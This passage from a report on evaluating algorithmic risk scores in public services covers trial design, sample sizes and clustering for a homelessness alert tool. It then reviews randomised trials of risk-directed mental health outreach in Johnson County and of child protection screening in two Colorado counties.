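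| 80% | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 90% | 90 | 12 | 116 | 90 |

A trial that compared only mean decision times would find no effect in any of these rows, even though at 90% flagged cases are decided well over an hour sooner and the rest almost half an hour later.

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes the same dependence on workload. It reports that patients with the target disease save an average of about two minutes when a radiologist is busy 30% of the time and about an hour at 80%. The paper's formulas and listed inputs seem to give roughly three minutes and 36 minutes instead, but the saving still grows with workload.

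The people who wait longer because of the tool may have urgent needs that it is not designed to detect. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a hospital in which software flags two of three kinds of stroke. Patients with the third kind waited longer than they would have without the software, although the researchers had ranked their condition as more urgent than one of the two flagged kinds. The StreetLink evaluators should therefore report waiting times by score as well as for the groups named in the protocol.

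Reordering the queue can change the average wait if some alerts take longer to read than others. Putting the quick ones first shortens it. StreetLink's models tended to give high scores to alerts with long descriptions, so a ranked queue might slightly lengthen the average wait. Automatic referral could shorten it by removing work from the queue.

### Whether faster decisions lead to better outcomes

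Wilde and colleagues expected faster decisions to help because the information in an alert would still be current. This is plausible, but comparing quick and slow decisions in the old records would not test it fairly. If volunteers tend to open the most promising alerts first, those alerts will have both the shortest waits and the best results even if speed makes no difference.

The X-ray trial was a good test of speed in its own setting because only the priority differed between the groups. In both, the software analysed every X-ray and the person writing the report could see its findings. The median report came 13 hours sooner with prioritisation, but there was no clear gain in any later step. Woznitza and colleagues think the saving was too small to matter and that hospitals lacked the capacity to organise the next tests quickly.

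An earlier trial by the same lead researcher, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), had a very different result. When radiographers reported immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 (p = 0.03). That trial included only 49 cancers, and it changed access to scans as well as the speed of reporting. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* tested software that detects blocked arteries in the brain. Among 243 patients, doctors began removing the clot 11 minutes sooner with the software.

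These trials suggest that an early decision helps most when the next step can start immediately, for example when a referral reaches an outreach team just before it goes out for the night.

A trial of the ranking tool could not isolate the effect of decision time on the number of people found, because the tool may change which alerts volunteers refer as well as how soon they refer them. Suppose it cuts the median decision time from 12 hours to 4 and raises the number of people found from 16 to 18 per 100 alerts. Dividing the two extra people by the eight hours saved would attribute the whole gain to speed, but some of the extra finds may come from alerts that volunteers would have turned down if they hadn't seen a high score.

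StreetLink could measure the effect of speed alone by randomising the order of review within a narrow band of scores. Suppose 4,000 alerts score between 0.50 and 0.55. A lottery sends half of them to the front of the band and half to the back, and volunteers cannot tell which half an alert is in. If they decide on the first half after a median of three hours and the second after a median of 15, and teams find the person in 18% of the first half and 15% of the second, earlier review has raised the share found by three percentage points. The denominator must include all alerts in each half, even those volunteers reject, because delay may lead them to reject an alert as out of date.

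The band should be narrow so that the lottery only swaps alerts with almost equal priority. StreetLink could also limit the extra wait to, say, a day. In February 2019, most alerts with no clear outcome had scores between 0.45 and 0.50, and volunteers had probably turned down many of these. A higher band would include more alerts that lead to a visit. The result would apply only to alerts in the band, and it should be broken down by time of arrival because the teams work at night.

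### How many referrals a trial needs

The developers hoped to raise the share of referrals in which a team finds the person from about 26% to 30%. A trial with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of the stated size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.26 and p₂ = 0.30, the required sample size is 7.85 × 0.4024 / 0.0016, or about 2,000 referrals per arm. It depends heavily on the size of the gain and the choice of outcome.

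| Outcome | Control | Tool | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, share of referrals | 26% | 30% | 2,000 referrals |
| Found, share of referrals | 26% | 28% | 7,700 referrals |
| Found, share of alerts | 15.6% | 18% | 3,800 alerts |
| In accommodation, share of referrals | 5% | 5.75% | 14,200 referrals |

Detecting a gain half as large takes a trial almost four times the size. The third row restates the first with a denominator that the tool cannot alter, assuming that volunteers refer 60% of alerts in both arms. The last row applies the same relative gain of 15% to accommodation, which is much rarer. Woznitza and colleagues had a similar problem with lung cancer. They needed 265 cases in each group but expected only about 0.6% of patients to have the disease, so they planned for 100,000 X-rays.

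The ambulance trial in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) was planned with too small a sample. It tested a risk score at two Swedish dispatch centres. When one ambulance became free and at least two lower-priority patients were waiting, the software marked the patient at highest risk. The researchers expected the share of ambulances sent to the sickest patient to rise from 65.3% to 70.3%, and planned to include 1,500 such situations. The formula above gives about 1,370 in each arm, or 2,740 in total, so the planned trial would have had a power of only about 55%.

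The trial ended at 1,245 situations after almost four years because it had to be included in a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the score and 62.5% without it (p = 0.047; 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 1.00 to 1.63). The result is encouraging, but it is barely significant, and small trials that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect.

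### Clusters and the design effect

If a lottery assigns whole clusters, such as areas or weeks, the trial needs more referrals because referrals in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With an average found rate of 26%, an ICC of 0.02 means that the clusters' true rates have a standard deviation of about six percentage points.

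The sample size must be multiplied by the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC for clusters of m referrals each. With 100 referrals per cluster and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. Each arm then needs about 5,900 referrals in 59 clusters.

StreetLink's monthly referrals ranged from 1,909 in May 2018 to 8,867 in January 2019. A trial that randomised single referrals would need about 4,000, which is fewer than were made in November 2018 but slightly more than in May and June 2018 combined. The clustered trial would need about 11,800. It would have reached that number early in January if it had started in November 2018, but not until September if it had started in April 2018.

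The clusters in the StreetLink protocol are two-week blocks, so a year has only 26. The monthly found rate had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points over the 14 months that Wilde and colleagues tabulate. If two-week rates have a standard deviation of two points, the trial needs about six blocks per arm, or 24 weeks in total, to detect a gain of four points. Detecting a gain of two points would take about 17 blocks per arm, or 68 weeks. Comparing each tool block with the control block next to it would remove some of the seasonal variation and might shorten the trial. Two-week rates could also vary more than assumed here, which StreetLink could check in its old records. In any case, the developers' plan for studies lasting a year or more looks sensible.

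### Planning values from an outreach trial

Test and Learn, a Cardiff University trial of nurses in street outreach teams, provides planning figures from a service for people sleeping rough, although it involves no algorithm. Its *Statistical Analysis Plan* (Condie, Riaz and colleagues, 2026) assumes 16 areas with 40 people each, an ICC of 0.1 and a loss of 10% of participants. The trial therefore has to start with 711 people to end with 640.

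The ICC of 0.1 is five times that in the StreetLink example and gives a design effect of 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9. The trial has 80% power only for an effect of at least 0.53 standard deviations. If 30% of people in the control areas had left homelessness after six months (an invented figure), an effect that large would require the nurses to raise this to about 54%, which few services achieve. The researchers call the trial a pilot, will report no p-values and want to find out whether a full trial is feasible.

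Including more people from the same areas would add little information. With an ICC of 0.1, 40 people in one area provide about as much information as eight independent people, and 120 provide about as much as nine. Under the protocol on ISRCTN, an area can therefore stop collecting data once it has 120 cases, because losing an area that found the work too burdensome would harm the trial far more than losing the extra cases.

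Loss to follow-up may do more harm through bias than through reduced power. Condie and colleagues will consider data collection successful if they learn the housing situation of more than 60% of people at six months, so they could lose almost 40% and still meet the target. This would barely reduce the power, because power depends mostly on the number of areas. But it could badly bias the result if outreach teams in one arm lose touch more often than those in the other with people who have moved into housing, or with those who are doing worst.

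### Enrolment, follow-up and total duration

The length of a trial can mean the enrolment period, when new cases enter; the follow-up period, for which evaluators track each case; or the total duration, which also includes preparation and analysis.

The Test and Learn researchers began recruiting areas in April 2024, and training the nurses took until November. They planned to enrol people from January to October 2025 and follow each of them for six months, so the last outcomes were due in April 2026. They intend to publish in March 2027, almost three years after the start. The ISRCTN registry entry gives 30 April 2026 as both the last day of enrolment and the end of the study, which would leave no time to follow the last people enrolled.

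The right length of follow-up depends on the outcome. A week is enough to learn whether a team found someone. For housing or a return to jail, a year or more is better, since a person may leave a hostel after a month or wait half a year for a flat. The child protection trial in the AEA RCT Registry measures many of its outcomes at 1, 2, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Fixed points like these give every case the same follow-up time. In the X-ray trial, however, follow-up ended for everyone on 5 June 2025, almost two years after the first X-rays but only five months after the last. When both the software and the human reader had seen nothing wrong, the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 177 days, so the trial probably missed some late diagnoses. It should have missed about as many in one group as in the other, because the lottery ran throughout enrolment.

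Within weeks of its last block, a StreetLink trial could therefore report how many people were found, and a year later it could report how many were still housed. Keeping the tool on for everyone during that year would not affect the first result, but it could obscure the tool's effect on the second, because people from the control blocks who were still outside might then benefit from it.

### Seasons, habits and early looks

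A winter trial would reach its sample size soonest, but its result might not hold in June, when the queue is shorter. Ideally, enrolment would cover a full year, with both arms running in every season.

A tool's effect can also change as staff get used to it. Suppose the tool adds nothing in the first month while volunteers learn to use it, four percentage points in each of the next three months, and two points a month after that as the novelty fades. The average gain would be three points in a four-month trial and 2.3 in a year-long trial, while the lasting gain is two. Evaluators can leave out a learning period if they fix its length beforehand, and they should report how the effect changes over time. Spangler and colleagues planned to check whether dispatchers followed the score more or less often over time. They also planned to look for steady improvement in the control group, which could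 mean that dispatchers were applying what they had learned from the scores.

Checking whether the effect changes during a trial takes a lot of data. The difference between the effects in the first and second halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a change as large as the effect itself would take four times as many cases as detecting the effect.

People often want to see results before a long trial ends. Evaluators can check the results several times and still keep the risk of a false positive at 5% by using stricter thresholds, but the trial may then need more referrals. With five equally strict looks, each requires p < 0.016, and the maximum sample rises by about 23%, from 2,000 to about 2,460 referrals per arm. If the early looks are very strict and the last is close to the usual 5%, the increase is only about 3%. A trial that stops early for success also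 tends to overestimate the effect, and it provides less evidence about the influence of seasons and habits.

When outcomes take months to measure, an interim analysis may come too late to reduce enrolment much. Condie and colleagues plan none for Test and Learn, where the first six-month results were due in July 2025, only three months before enrolment was to end.

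## A trial of mental health outreach directed by risk scores

Johnson County, Kansas, is a suburban county of about 600,000 people on the edge of Kansas City. The crisis team at its mental health centre had time to contact an extra 100 people a month. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* reports a trial in which a model scored the candidates for outreach and a lottery created a control group. The trial was too small for clear conclusions about most of the possible benefits of outreach.

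### The model and its accuracy

The project began in 2016 with Data Science for Social Good, the fellowship programme that later built StreetLink's models. The Johnson County model is also a random forest. It predicts whether someone released from jail in the past three years will be booked into jail again within a year, using records from the jail, the mental health centre, the health department, ambulance crews and two police departments. About 27,000 people have a score at any time. For the outreach, the county considered only the 8,000 or so who lived there and had some sign of a mental health need, such as their answers to a screening questionnaire at the jail.

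The developers tested the model month by month on past data. In the last validation year, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned to jail. That was 4.8 times the average rate, which must have been about 17%. The model did 12% better than ranking people by their bookings in the previous year, so that simple rule would have picked about 73 people who returned to jail. As in Allegheny County, the simple rule would have achieved most of the model's improvement over choosing people at random.

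During the trial, 51% of the control group's highest-risk tier returned to jail within a year. This confirms that the model can identify people at high risk, although the rate is well below 82%. Some drop was likely, because the 82% came from a single list of 100 people, while the trial went through about 500 people in this tier over nine months. Jail bookings also fell during the pandemic, which overlapped with the follow-up.

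In an earlier analysis by the same researchers, white people who later returned to jail were 50% more likely to be on the model's list than others who returned. The researchers could close this gap by using different cut-offs for different groups, with no loss of overall precision.

### One lottery and three tiers

The lottery assigned each person to the outreach group or the control group only once, at the start of the study or when they first appeared in the data. With a new lottery every month, someone could have been a control in May and received outreach in June, so their outcomes over the next year would not have belonged clearly to either group.

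Each month, the researchers drew up a list of 100 people from each group. They divided the places between three tiers of risk.

| Tier | Part of the ranking | Places a month | Who got them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Top fifth | 40 | A random 40 of the group's 50 highest-scored people |
| Middle | Middle fifth | 40 | A random choice from the whole tier |
| Lowest | Bottom two-fifths | 20 | A random choice from the whole tier |

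The crisis team tried to contact everyone on the outreach list, first by phone and then by knocking on their door. The team did not know anyone's tier or rank, so it could not try harder with the people at highest risk. Nobody could be on more than two monthly lists in a year, and people stayed in the tier in which they were first listed.

The researchers estimated the intention-to-treat effect because the outreach team could not find some people, others refused to talk, and the county often had no record of whether a voicemail or a card on the door had reached anyone.

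People in the control group could still receive the county's existing help. Since March 2017, staff had been phoning residents whose answers to an eight-question jail screen suggested severe mental illness, usually within a day of their release. Batistich, Evans and Phillips (2021), in *Reducing Re-arrests through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach*, compared these residents with people from neighbouring counties who left the same jail but were not eligible for a call. After the calls began, the share back in jail within 60 days fell by 7.8 percentage points more among residents than among the others. That study did not assign calls by lottery, but if the calls did work, the trial measured the benefit of adding outreach to an already useful service, and a county with no such service might gain more. However, only 10 of the 100 people at highest risk in January 2019 had any contact with the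 mental health centre in the following month, so most of the controls may have had little help.

### How many people took part

The preprint's text gives a sample size of 3,221, with 1,009 participants in the highest tier, but its table of sample sizes adds up to 1,523, with 508 in the highest tier.

The smaller number is almost certainly right. Enrolment ran for nine months, from May 2019 to January 2020, so the outreach lists had at most 900 places. The 784 people in the table's outreach group would fit on those lists, but a total of 3,221 would put about 1,600 people in that group. The published standard errors also match the table. With 508 people and a booking rate of about 50%, the difference between the groups should have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, as reported. With 1,009 people, it would be about 3.1. No corrected version appears to be public. The submission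 history of *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* contains only a draft from September 2025, which includes a reminder to add the funders.

The table also shows that 276 different people filled the highest-tier places in the outreach group and 232 in the control group, although both groups had the same number of places. One possible reason is a rule that kept people off the lists for two months after any contact with the crisis team. The outreach itself would trigger this rule, so the outreach list may have included more people from further down the ranking, who were slightly less likely to return to jail. That would make the outreach look more effective than it was. The bias is probably small, because the two groups had similar histories of bookings and days in jail and the analysis adjusts for both.

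### Results in the highest tier

The table shows the results for the highest tier over one year. The confidence intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of outreach | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the centre's services | 16% | +10.8 points | 3.5 | +3.9 to +17.7 | 0.002 |
| Entered one of its programmes | 10% | +4.5 points | 2.8 | −1.0 to +10.0 | 0.10 |
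| Ambulance call-out | 17% | −2.9 points | 3.2 | −9.2 to +3.4 | 0.37 |
| Arrest | 24% | −6.0 points | 3.7 | −13.3 to +1.3 | 0.10 |
| New jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | 4.5 | −12.5 to +5.1 | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 6.8 | −25.1 to +1.5 | 0.08 |

The only clear result is that more people used the centre's mental health services. Some of them might otherwise have gone to another provider, whose records the researchers did not have. But the crisis team also referred people to other providers, and the data would miss any care those people received there.

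The other five results all point in the hoped-for direction, but each could be due to chance. The preprint does not name a primary outcome, so the p-values need a correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction, multiplying each p-value by six, gives 0.012 for the use of services, which is still convincing, but 0.48 for days in jail and 0.60 for arrests. This correction is too strict for outcomes that overlap, as arrests, bookings and days in jail do. Because those three overlap, their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate outcomes would be.

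The researchers also decided to focus on the highest tier after seeing the results. They had expected that these people's needs might be too great for the outreach to help, and that people at moderate risk would benefit more. The effects on arrests, bookings and days in jail were small and inconsistent in the two lower tiers. Correcting for all 18 combinations of outcome and tier gives a p-value of 0.036 for the use of services.

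The trial had little chance of detecting a realistic fall in bookings. With a standard error of 4.5 points, it had 80% power only for a fall of about 12.6 points, from 51% to 38%, which is a lot to expect from a phone call and a visit. Detecting a fall of 3.7 points would take about 2,900 people in each group. The result for bookings is compatible with both a large benefit and a small harm, so it is not evidence that outreach fails.

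The fall of almost 12 days in jail would be a cut of about a quarter, but an average like this can depend on a few people with very long stays. The figure also leaves out state prisons, so if a person moved from the jail to a prison, their days there would not be counted. The arrest data cover only two cities, where 57% of the participants lived.

The county hired no extra staff for the outreach, so the team's hours came from other work. If that work would have helped people in the control group, some of the difference between the groups could be due to the control group losing that help.

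### What the trial compared

The trial compared extra outreach with no extra outreach at each level of risk. The county could therefore conclude that extra outreach probably gets more high-risk people into care, but not that the county needs a model to choose those people.

To find out, the county would have had to give some of the 100 places to people from a rival list, based on staff judgement or on bookings in the past year. The bookings list would probably share many names with the model's, so with 100 places a month that comparison could take many years.

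### High risk and high benefit

Some people at high risk of returning to jail may return even if they receive outreach. The model estimates only their risk without outreach, and the old records could not show whether the new outreach would reduce that risk because nobody in them had received it.

There is still reason to expect the two to be related. If only 5% of a group would return to jail, outreach can prevent at most 5 returns per 100 people. If outreach cut everyone's odds of returning by a fifth, for example, it would prevent about one return per 100 people in that group.

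| Chance of return without outreach | Chance with outreach | Returns prevented per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 3.3 |
| 51% | 45.4% | 5.6 |
| 82% | 78.5% | 3.5 |

The benefit is largest for people whose chance of returning to jail is close to 50%, which is also the rate in the trial's highest tier. On this assumption, a list of people with an 82% chance would be more accurate, but outreach to the people on it would help less.

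Comparing the tiers gives only modest evidence on whether benefit rises with risk. The effects look larger in the highest tier, but the difference between tiers needs its own test. If 10% of the middle tier's control group were arrested (an invented figure) and outreach had no effect in that tier, the difference between that zero effect and the six-point fall in the highest tier would have a p-value of about 0.17. The trial also took people only from near the top of the ranking and from the middle fifth downwards, so it provides little evidence about those in between, who might benefit just as much.

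Targeting the people at highest risk worked poorly in a much larger experiment. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied text and email reminders to students in New York to renew their applications for financial aid. In the 2017 trial of 25,167 students, the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%. Reminding only the half of students least likely to apply would have achieved less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone, which is worse than choosing half at random. These students were also hard to persuade, and some had already dropped out. Choosing the students with the largest estimated benefit did much better. The best method assumed, as in the table above, that a reminder changes everyone's odds by the same proportion, and it would have achieved about 75% of the gain with half the reminders.

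The pattern varies from one service to another. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, reanalysed five randomised trials, including trials of job training, grants to very poor families in India and smaller school classes. In most, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain, and the job training trial showed no such trend. The trial of class sizes was the only one in which targeting by estimated benefit clearly did better than targeting by risk. When Sharma and Wilder gave the model some of the outcomes in advance, to imitate much better data, targeting by benefit did better in all five.

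The practical difficulty is therefore a lack of data. Johnson County's researchers suggest that trial results could one day be used to train a model to predict who benefits, but 1,523 people are far too few for that when even the average effect on bookings is unclear. Until there is more evidence, the county can reasonably start by prioritizing people by risk, provided it keeps some outreach for people ranked lower and continues to compare the results.

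### Other trials of help directed by scores

A completed trial in Chicago comes closer to comparing a model's choices with those of staff. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) tested a programme that offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy. An algorithm used police records to choose some of the men, outreach workers chose others, and a third, smaller group came from prisons and jails. A lottery then decided which of the 2,456 men received an offer.

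| | Algorithm's choices | Outreach workers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the trial | 1,232 | 878 |
| Predicted risk of involvement in violent gun crime | 13.7% | 8.9% |
| Actual rate among controls | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| Started the programme if offered it | 37% | 78% |
| Effect of an offer on serious violence, in standard deviations | +0.04 (p = 0.53) | −0.10 (p = 0.03) |

The p-values in the table account for the three referral routes. Across all the men, the offer had no clear effect on the main measure of serious violence (p = 0.26). Arrests for shootings and homicides fell (p = 0.05), but the p-value rose to 0.13 after a correction for testing three kinds of violence.

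The algorithm selected men at slightly higher risk than the outreach workers did, but only the men the workers chose clearly benefited. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that higher take-up among these men cannot fully explain the difference. The workers' ability to judge who would benefit does not explain it alone either, because the improvement was concentrated among the men they chose who also had high predicted risk, a finding the paper describes as exploratory. If it holds up elsewhere, a service might do best to start with people whom both the model and its staff would choose.

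*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* reports a stepped-wedge trial in Wales, where doctors received risk scores and decided for themselves how to use them. The trial covered 32 general practices with 230,099 patients. The software sorted patients into four levels of risk of an emergency hospital admission, and the practices also received training and support. Emergency admissions rose by 1%, although the software was meant to reduce them, and costs to the health service rose by £76 per patient (95% confidence interval £46 to £106). Patients also spent more time in hospital and had more outpatient visits. This greater use of services was a sign of failure, although in Johnson County it was the main sign of success. A count of visits cannot show whether people needed the care, so evaluators should decide beforehand which kinds of use the outreach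 is meant to increase.

A larger trial under way in Los Angeles County uses a model to identify users of county services who are at risk of homelessness. In the data used to develop the model, 24% of the people it rated as high risk became homeless, compared with 7% of everyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025). The programme cannot serve everyone on its lists, so it chooses people for outreach at random. Staff offer them support and financial help, which averages $6,469 per household according to Los Angeles County (2025). The California Policy Lab (2024), the university research group that built the model, has been running the trial since February 2023 and expects to analyse the results in 2027.

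The figures so far come from a pilot without a lottery. People who enrolled were 71% less likely to enter a shelter or meet a street outreach team within 18 months than similar people who did not enrol, according to the California Policy Lab's *New Report*. However, people who answer the phone and accept help may differ from those who don't in ways the records don't show. The trial avoids this problem by comparing everyone referred to the programme with similar people who were not referred, according to the California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit*. Like the trial in Johnson County, it does not test other ways of choosing whom to help.

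## Two trials that gave child protection teams access to a risk score

In Johnson County, a model helped choose people for outreach, but the crisis team never saw their scores. StreetLink's volunteers would see the scores and could ignore them. Two trials in Colorado tested a tool like this in child protection, giving teams of social workers a risk score to consult when deciding which families to investigate. In one county, children whose teams had the score later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. In the other county, the score seems to have changed little.

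### Deciding which reports to investigate

*Better Together*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes the first trial without naming the county, which a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) identifies as Larimer County. Child protection staff there receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect, called referrals, mostly from people legally required to make them, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers review the new reports. They look up each family's history, discuss what the caller said and decide together whether to send an investigator, which they do for about 30% of reports. Many of the families who aren't investigated never learn that anyone reported them.

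The tool scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The risk rises steeply towards the top of the scale, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. The model uses nothing from the new report, so the team always has important information that the score doesn't reflect.

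Like the child protection teams, StreetLink's volunteers have a few minutes to judge a stranger's situation from somebody else's short description, and too few colleagues to follow up every case. But a child protection investigation is coercive, since the parents have not asked for it and can lose their child. An unnecessary outreach visit mostly wastes the team's time, whereas a child protection agency that investigates too readily does harm.

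The Colorado tools also did not change the queue. Teams discussed every report regardless of its score, so the trials tested whether seeing a score changes decisions, not whether dealing with some cases sooner helps.

### The trial in Larimer County

The trial ran for 17 months, from November 2020 to March 2022. A lottery decided once for each household whether the team could see that household's scores. For households in the control group, the same screen showed no score. The analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Consulting the tool was voluntary, but teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where they could see one.

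Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit for each child, starting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. They put each count on a common scale by subtracting the control group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then averaged the six and rescaled the result in the same way to get the harm index.

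| Visits per child | Control group | Effect of access to the score | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admission | 0.543 | −0.069 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −0.034 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −0.016 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −0.034 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Deliberate injury | 0.015 | −0.005 | −34% | 0.14 |
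| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −0.002 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.050 | – | 0.046 |

All six counts fell, but none of the falls is significant at the 5% level. The change in the index is only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.099 to −0.001. The paper's abstract highlights the fall in injuries, but the data are consistent with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise.

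Much of the effect comes from a few children. Grimon and Mills looked separately at the 1% of children with the highest index, and found 60% fewer of them in the group with the score (p = 0.004). That 1% is 47 of the 4,681 children. Based on the published rates, about 31 of them were in the control group and 16 in the group with the score. Their index values ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If they averaged 5 (an invented figure), the difference in numbers between the groups would alone account for about 0.044 of the 0.050 effect.

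This result is fragile because it depends on 47 children, and Grimon and Mills had not planned the comparison. It could still be the most encouraging result in the trial, because preventing the worst cases is what a child protection agency most wants. Their estimate that the tool pays for itself depends on the same children. They compare the savings from 20 fewer maltreated children, at a public cost of at least $62,500 each, with the cost of the tool's first two years, about $280,000.

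### How firm the result is

The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists about 20 primary outcomes. The note on hospital records that the researchers added after the trial had ended includes all six parts of the index, but not the index itself. Grimon and Mills acknowledge this and report results for other ways of combining the visits. The direction of the result is the same in each case, but its statistical significance varies. Weighting the parts differently gives p-values of 0.045 and 0.050, adding up the six counts gives 0.051, and counting each visit once, however many categories it falls into, gives 0.10.

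The estimated fall in injuries has also shrunk over time, from 32% in an abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) to 29% in a January 2025 version of the paper and 21% in the February 2026 version.

The 2024 abstract also reported that teams with the score investigated more low-risk children and fewer high-risk ones. Grimon and Mills later traced an anomaly of this kind to 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that did not use the tool, and they now exclude these children. This correction is sensible, but it should normally strengthen the estimate for injuries, so it does not explain why that estimate fell.

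Software errors interfered with the lottery twice. In the first five months, the system overwrote some assignments, and the researchers had to drop 238 children whose original group they could not establish. The attempted repair caused the second error. From March 2021, the system drew lots separately for each child with no mother on record, and if any child in a family was assigned to the tool group, the whole family was too. Three such siblings had a ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 chance of being in the control group, instead of 1/2.

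Large families therefore ended up with the tool more often, which would bias the result if their children have more or fewer injuries than others. Grimon and Mills adjust for this by comparing families only with others of the same size, since chance still decided which of those families got the tool. After this adjustment, the two groups look alike on recorded characteristics (p = 0.75). The error probably explains most of the difference in group size (about 2,580 and 2,100 children).

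The adjustment cannot account for another 80 children, who moved from the control group to the tool group when households merged. Grimon and Mills still count them as controls. Under the extreme assumption that none of the 80 would have had any of these hospital visits, the effect on the index shrinks to −0.041 (p = 0.10).

The same workers handled both groups, so control families could have benefited from what the workers learned from the scores, or received less of the workers' attention. Grimon and Mills checked whether control children did worse on days when more of the other reports came with a score. They found no sign of this, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.04 standard deviations, so they could have missed harm from lost attention almost as large as the tool's estimated effect.

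Two other checks are similarly weak. Rates of childhood cancer, which the tool should not affect, did not differ significantly between the groups, but there were too few cases for this comparison to be very informative. For 11% of children in the tool group, the team tried to see the score but could not, and these children did no better than the control group. But there were only about 300 of them, so the estimate is also compatible with the full effect.

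### What the score changed

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had access to the score, and access did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. In both groups, the investigation rate hardly varied with the score, partly because the law requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, and partly because the agency had recently investigated many of the high-scoring families.

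If harm fell, the teams must have chosen differently among children with similar scores, and some evidence suggests they did. The lottery made the two groups equally at risk initially. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the tool group (p ≈ 0.07), which suggests that teams with the tool were better at recognising who was safe. Among children whom the teams did investigate, investigators found injuries on about 11% in the tool group and 6% in the control group.

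Some of the difference between the groups among children whom the agency initially did not investigate may come from later decisions. Many of these children appeared in later reports, when the tool group's teams could again see a score. Grimon and Mills found a similar but less precise result among children whom the agency never investigated during the trial.

They suggest that the score summed up a long history and left the team free to think about the new allegation. The teams' notes modestly support this. Teams with the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody (up 4 percentage points from 59%, p = 0.06) and to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior" (up 4 points from 65%, p = 0.04). The benefit also seemed concentrated in cases where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or had a long discussion. But a model that predicted from the topics in the notes whether a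 team had the score did only slightly better than guessing.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. The control group had 16.6 injury visits per 100 children, and the group with the tool had 3.4 fewer. Suppose, as an illustration, that for every 100 children, the score led teams to investigate 10 they would otherwise have left alone, and to leave alone 10 others, who came to no harm as a result. Each swap would then have to prevent an average of 0.34 injury visits, about twice the control group's average per child. This is possible if the teams identified children in serious danger and the investigations protected them, but it is a lot to expect, so the true effect on injuries is probably smaller than 21%.

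The change in who was investigated may also have benefited some Black families. In the control group, teams investigated low-scoring Black children over 40 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children. When teams could see the score, this gap almost disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The preregistered analysis, which uses the full scale of scores, found a result in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but not significantly. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which was caused by an error in the statistical code.

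Grimon and Mills used the control group to estimate what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Nobody tested this policy, which would have been unlawful. Their assumptions favoured the model, but the model alone still did no better than the teams with the score, and the difference was too uncertain to show which was better. This is a small reason for StreetLink to try showing scores to volunteers before trying automatic referral.

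### The trial in Douglas County

The Douglas County trial began in February 2019. In an abstract for the American Economic Association, its researchers, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, said they aimed to measure whether access to a score changed investigation decisions, later reports, foster care placements and how long decisions took. The tool was older than Larimer's but related to it, and used the same 1-to-20 scale. A score below 9 meant a risk of removal under 5%, and a score of 20 meant a risk of 35%.

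Grimon and Mills report modest effects, with slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to the children. They attribute this to disruption from COVID-19 and to the lottery, which decided whether each day's team had the score, so a family reported again went through a new lottery.

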